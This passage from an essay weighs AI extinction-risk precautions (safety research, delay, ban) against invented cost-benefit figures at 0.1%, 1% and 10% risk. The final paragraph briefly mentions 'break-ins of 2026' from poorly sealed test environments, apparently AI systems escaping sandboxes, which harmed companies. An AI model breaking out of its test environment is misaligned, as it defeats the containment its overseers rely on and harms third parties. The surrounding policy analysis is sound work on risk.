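Hellman admits that the 1957 rule is open to question. Its main weakness here is that it ignores benefits. Nuclear weapons may have prevented large conventional wars, and AI may cure diseases, so accepting a risk above the limit could still be better than the alternative. But people in countries without nuclear weapons or leading AI companies also bear the risks and may get fewer of the benefits.

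AI companies' published thresholds generally concern what a model can do, such as automating AI research, and don't set a maximum probability of catastrophe. Max Tegmark's proposed Compton constant would at least give regulators a probability to compare with such a limit.

### Decisions at 0.1%, 1% and 10%

Most disagreements about p(doom) matter only for some decisions. The table compares the lives each precaution would save, on average, if the chance of extinction from AI is 0.1%, 1% or 10%. The benefits and harms are invented, and the harms include deaths from diseases that AI would have cured sooner without the precaution.

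| Precaution | Cost in lives | Share of risk removed | Saved at 0.1% | Saved at 1% | Saved at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion of safety research | 1,000 | 1% | 80,000 | 800,000 | 8 million |
| Ten-year delay | 20 million | 50% | 4 million | 40 million | 400 million |
| Permanent ban | 500 million | 90% | 7.2 million | 72 million | 720 million |

The research is worth funding at all three probabilities, the delay is worthwhile only at 1% and 10%, and the ban only at 10%. A precaution breaks even when the probability equals the number of lives given up for it, divided by the share of the risk it removes and by eight billion. The break-even probability is 0.5% for the delay and about 7% for the ban.

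Someone who can't say whether the risk is 1% or 5% can therefore still decide about both the ban and the delay. Someone unsure whether it is 0.1% or 1% can reject the ban, but needs a better estimate of the risk or better evidence about costs before deciding on the delay. Values can matter as much as the probability. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations would favour the delay even at 0.1%, unless they thought it would leave humanity exposed to other dangers for too long.

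The case for some precautions doesn't depend on p(doom). Sealing test environments properly would have prevented the break-ins of 2026, which harmed real companies. Better screening of synthetic DNA orders would make it harder for terrorists to obtain a pathogen, with or without AI. Similarly, reliable communication between the leaders of nuclear states costs little and would be useful in any crisis, whether the annual risk of nuclear war is 0.1% or 1%. Abolishing nuclear weapons is more like the ban on AI, because the case for it depends on how likely nuclear war is and how many conventional wars the weapons prevent.
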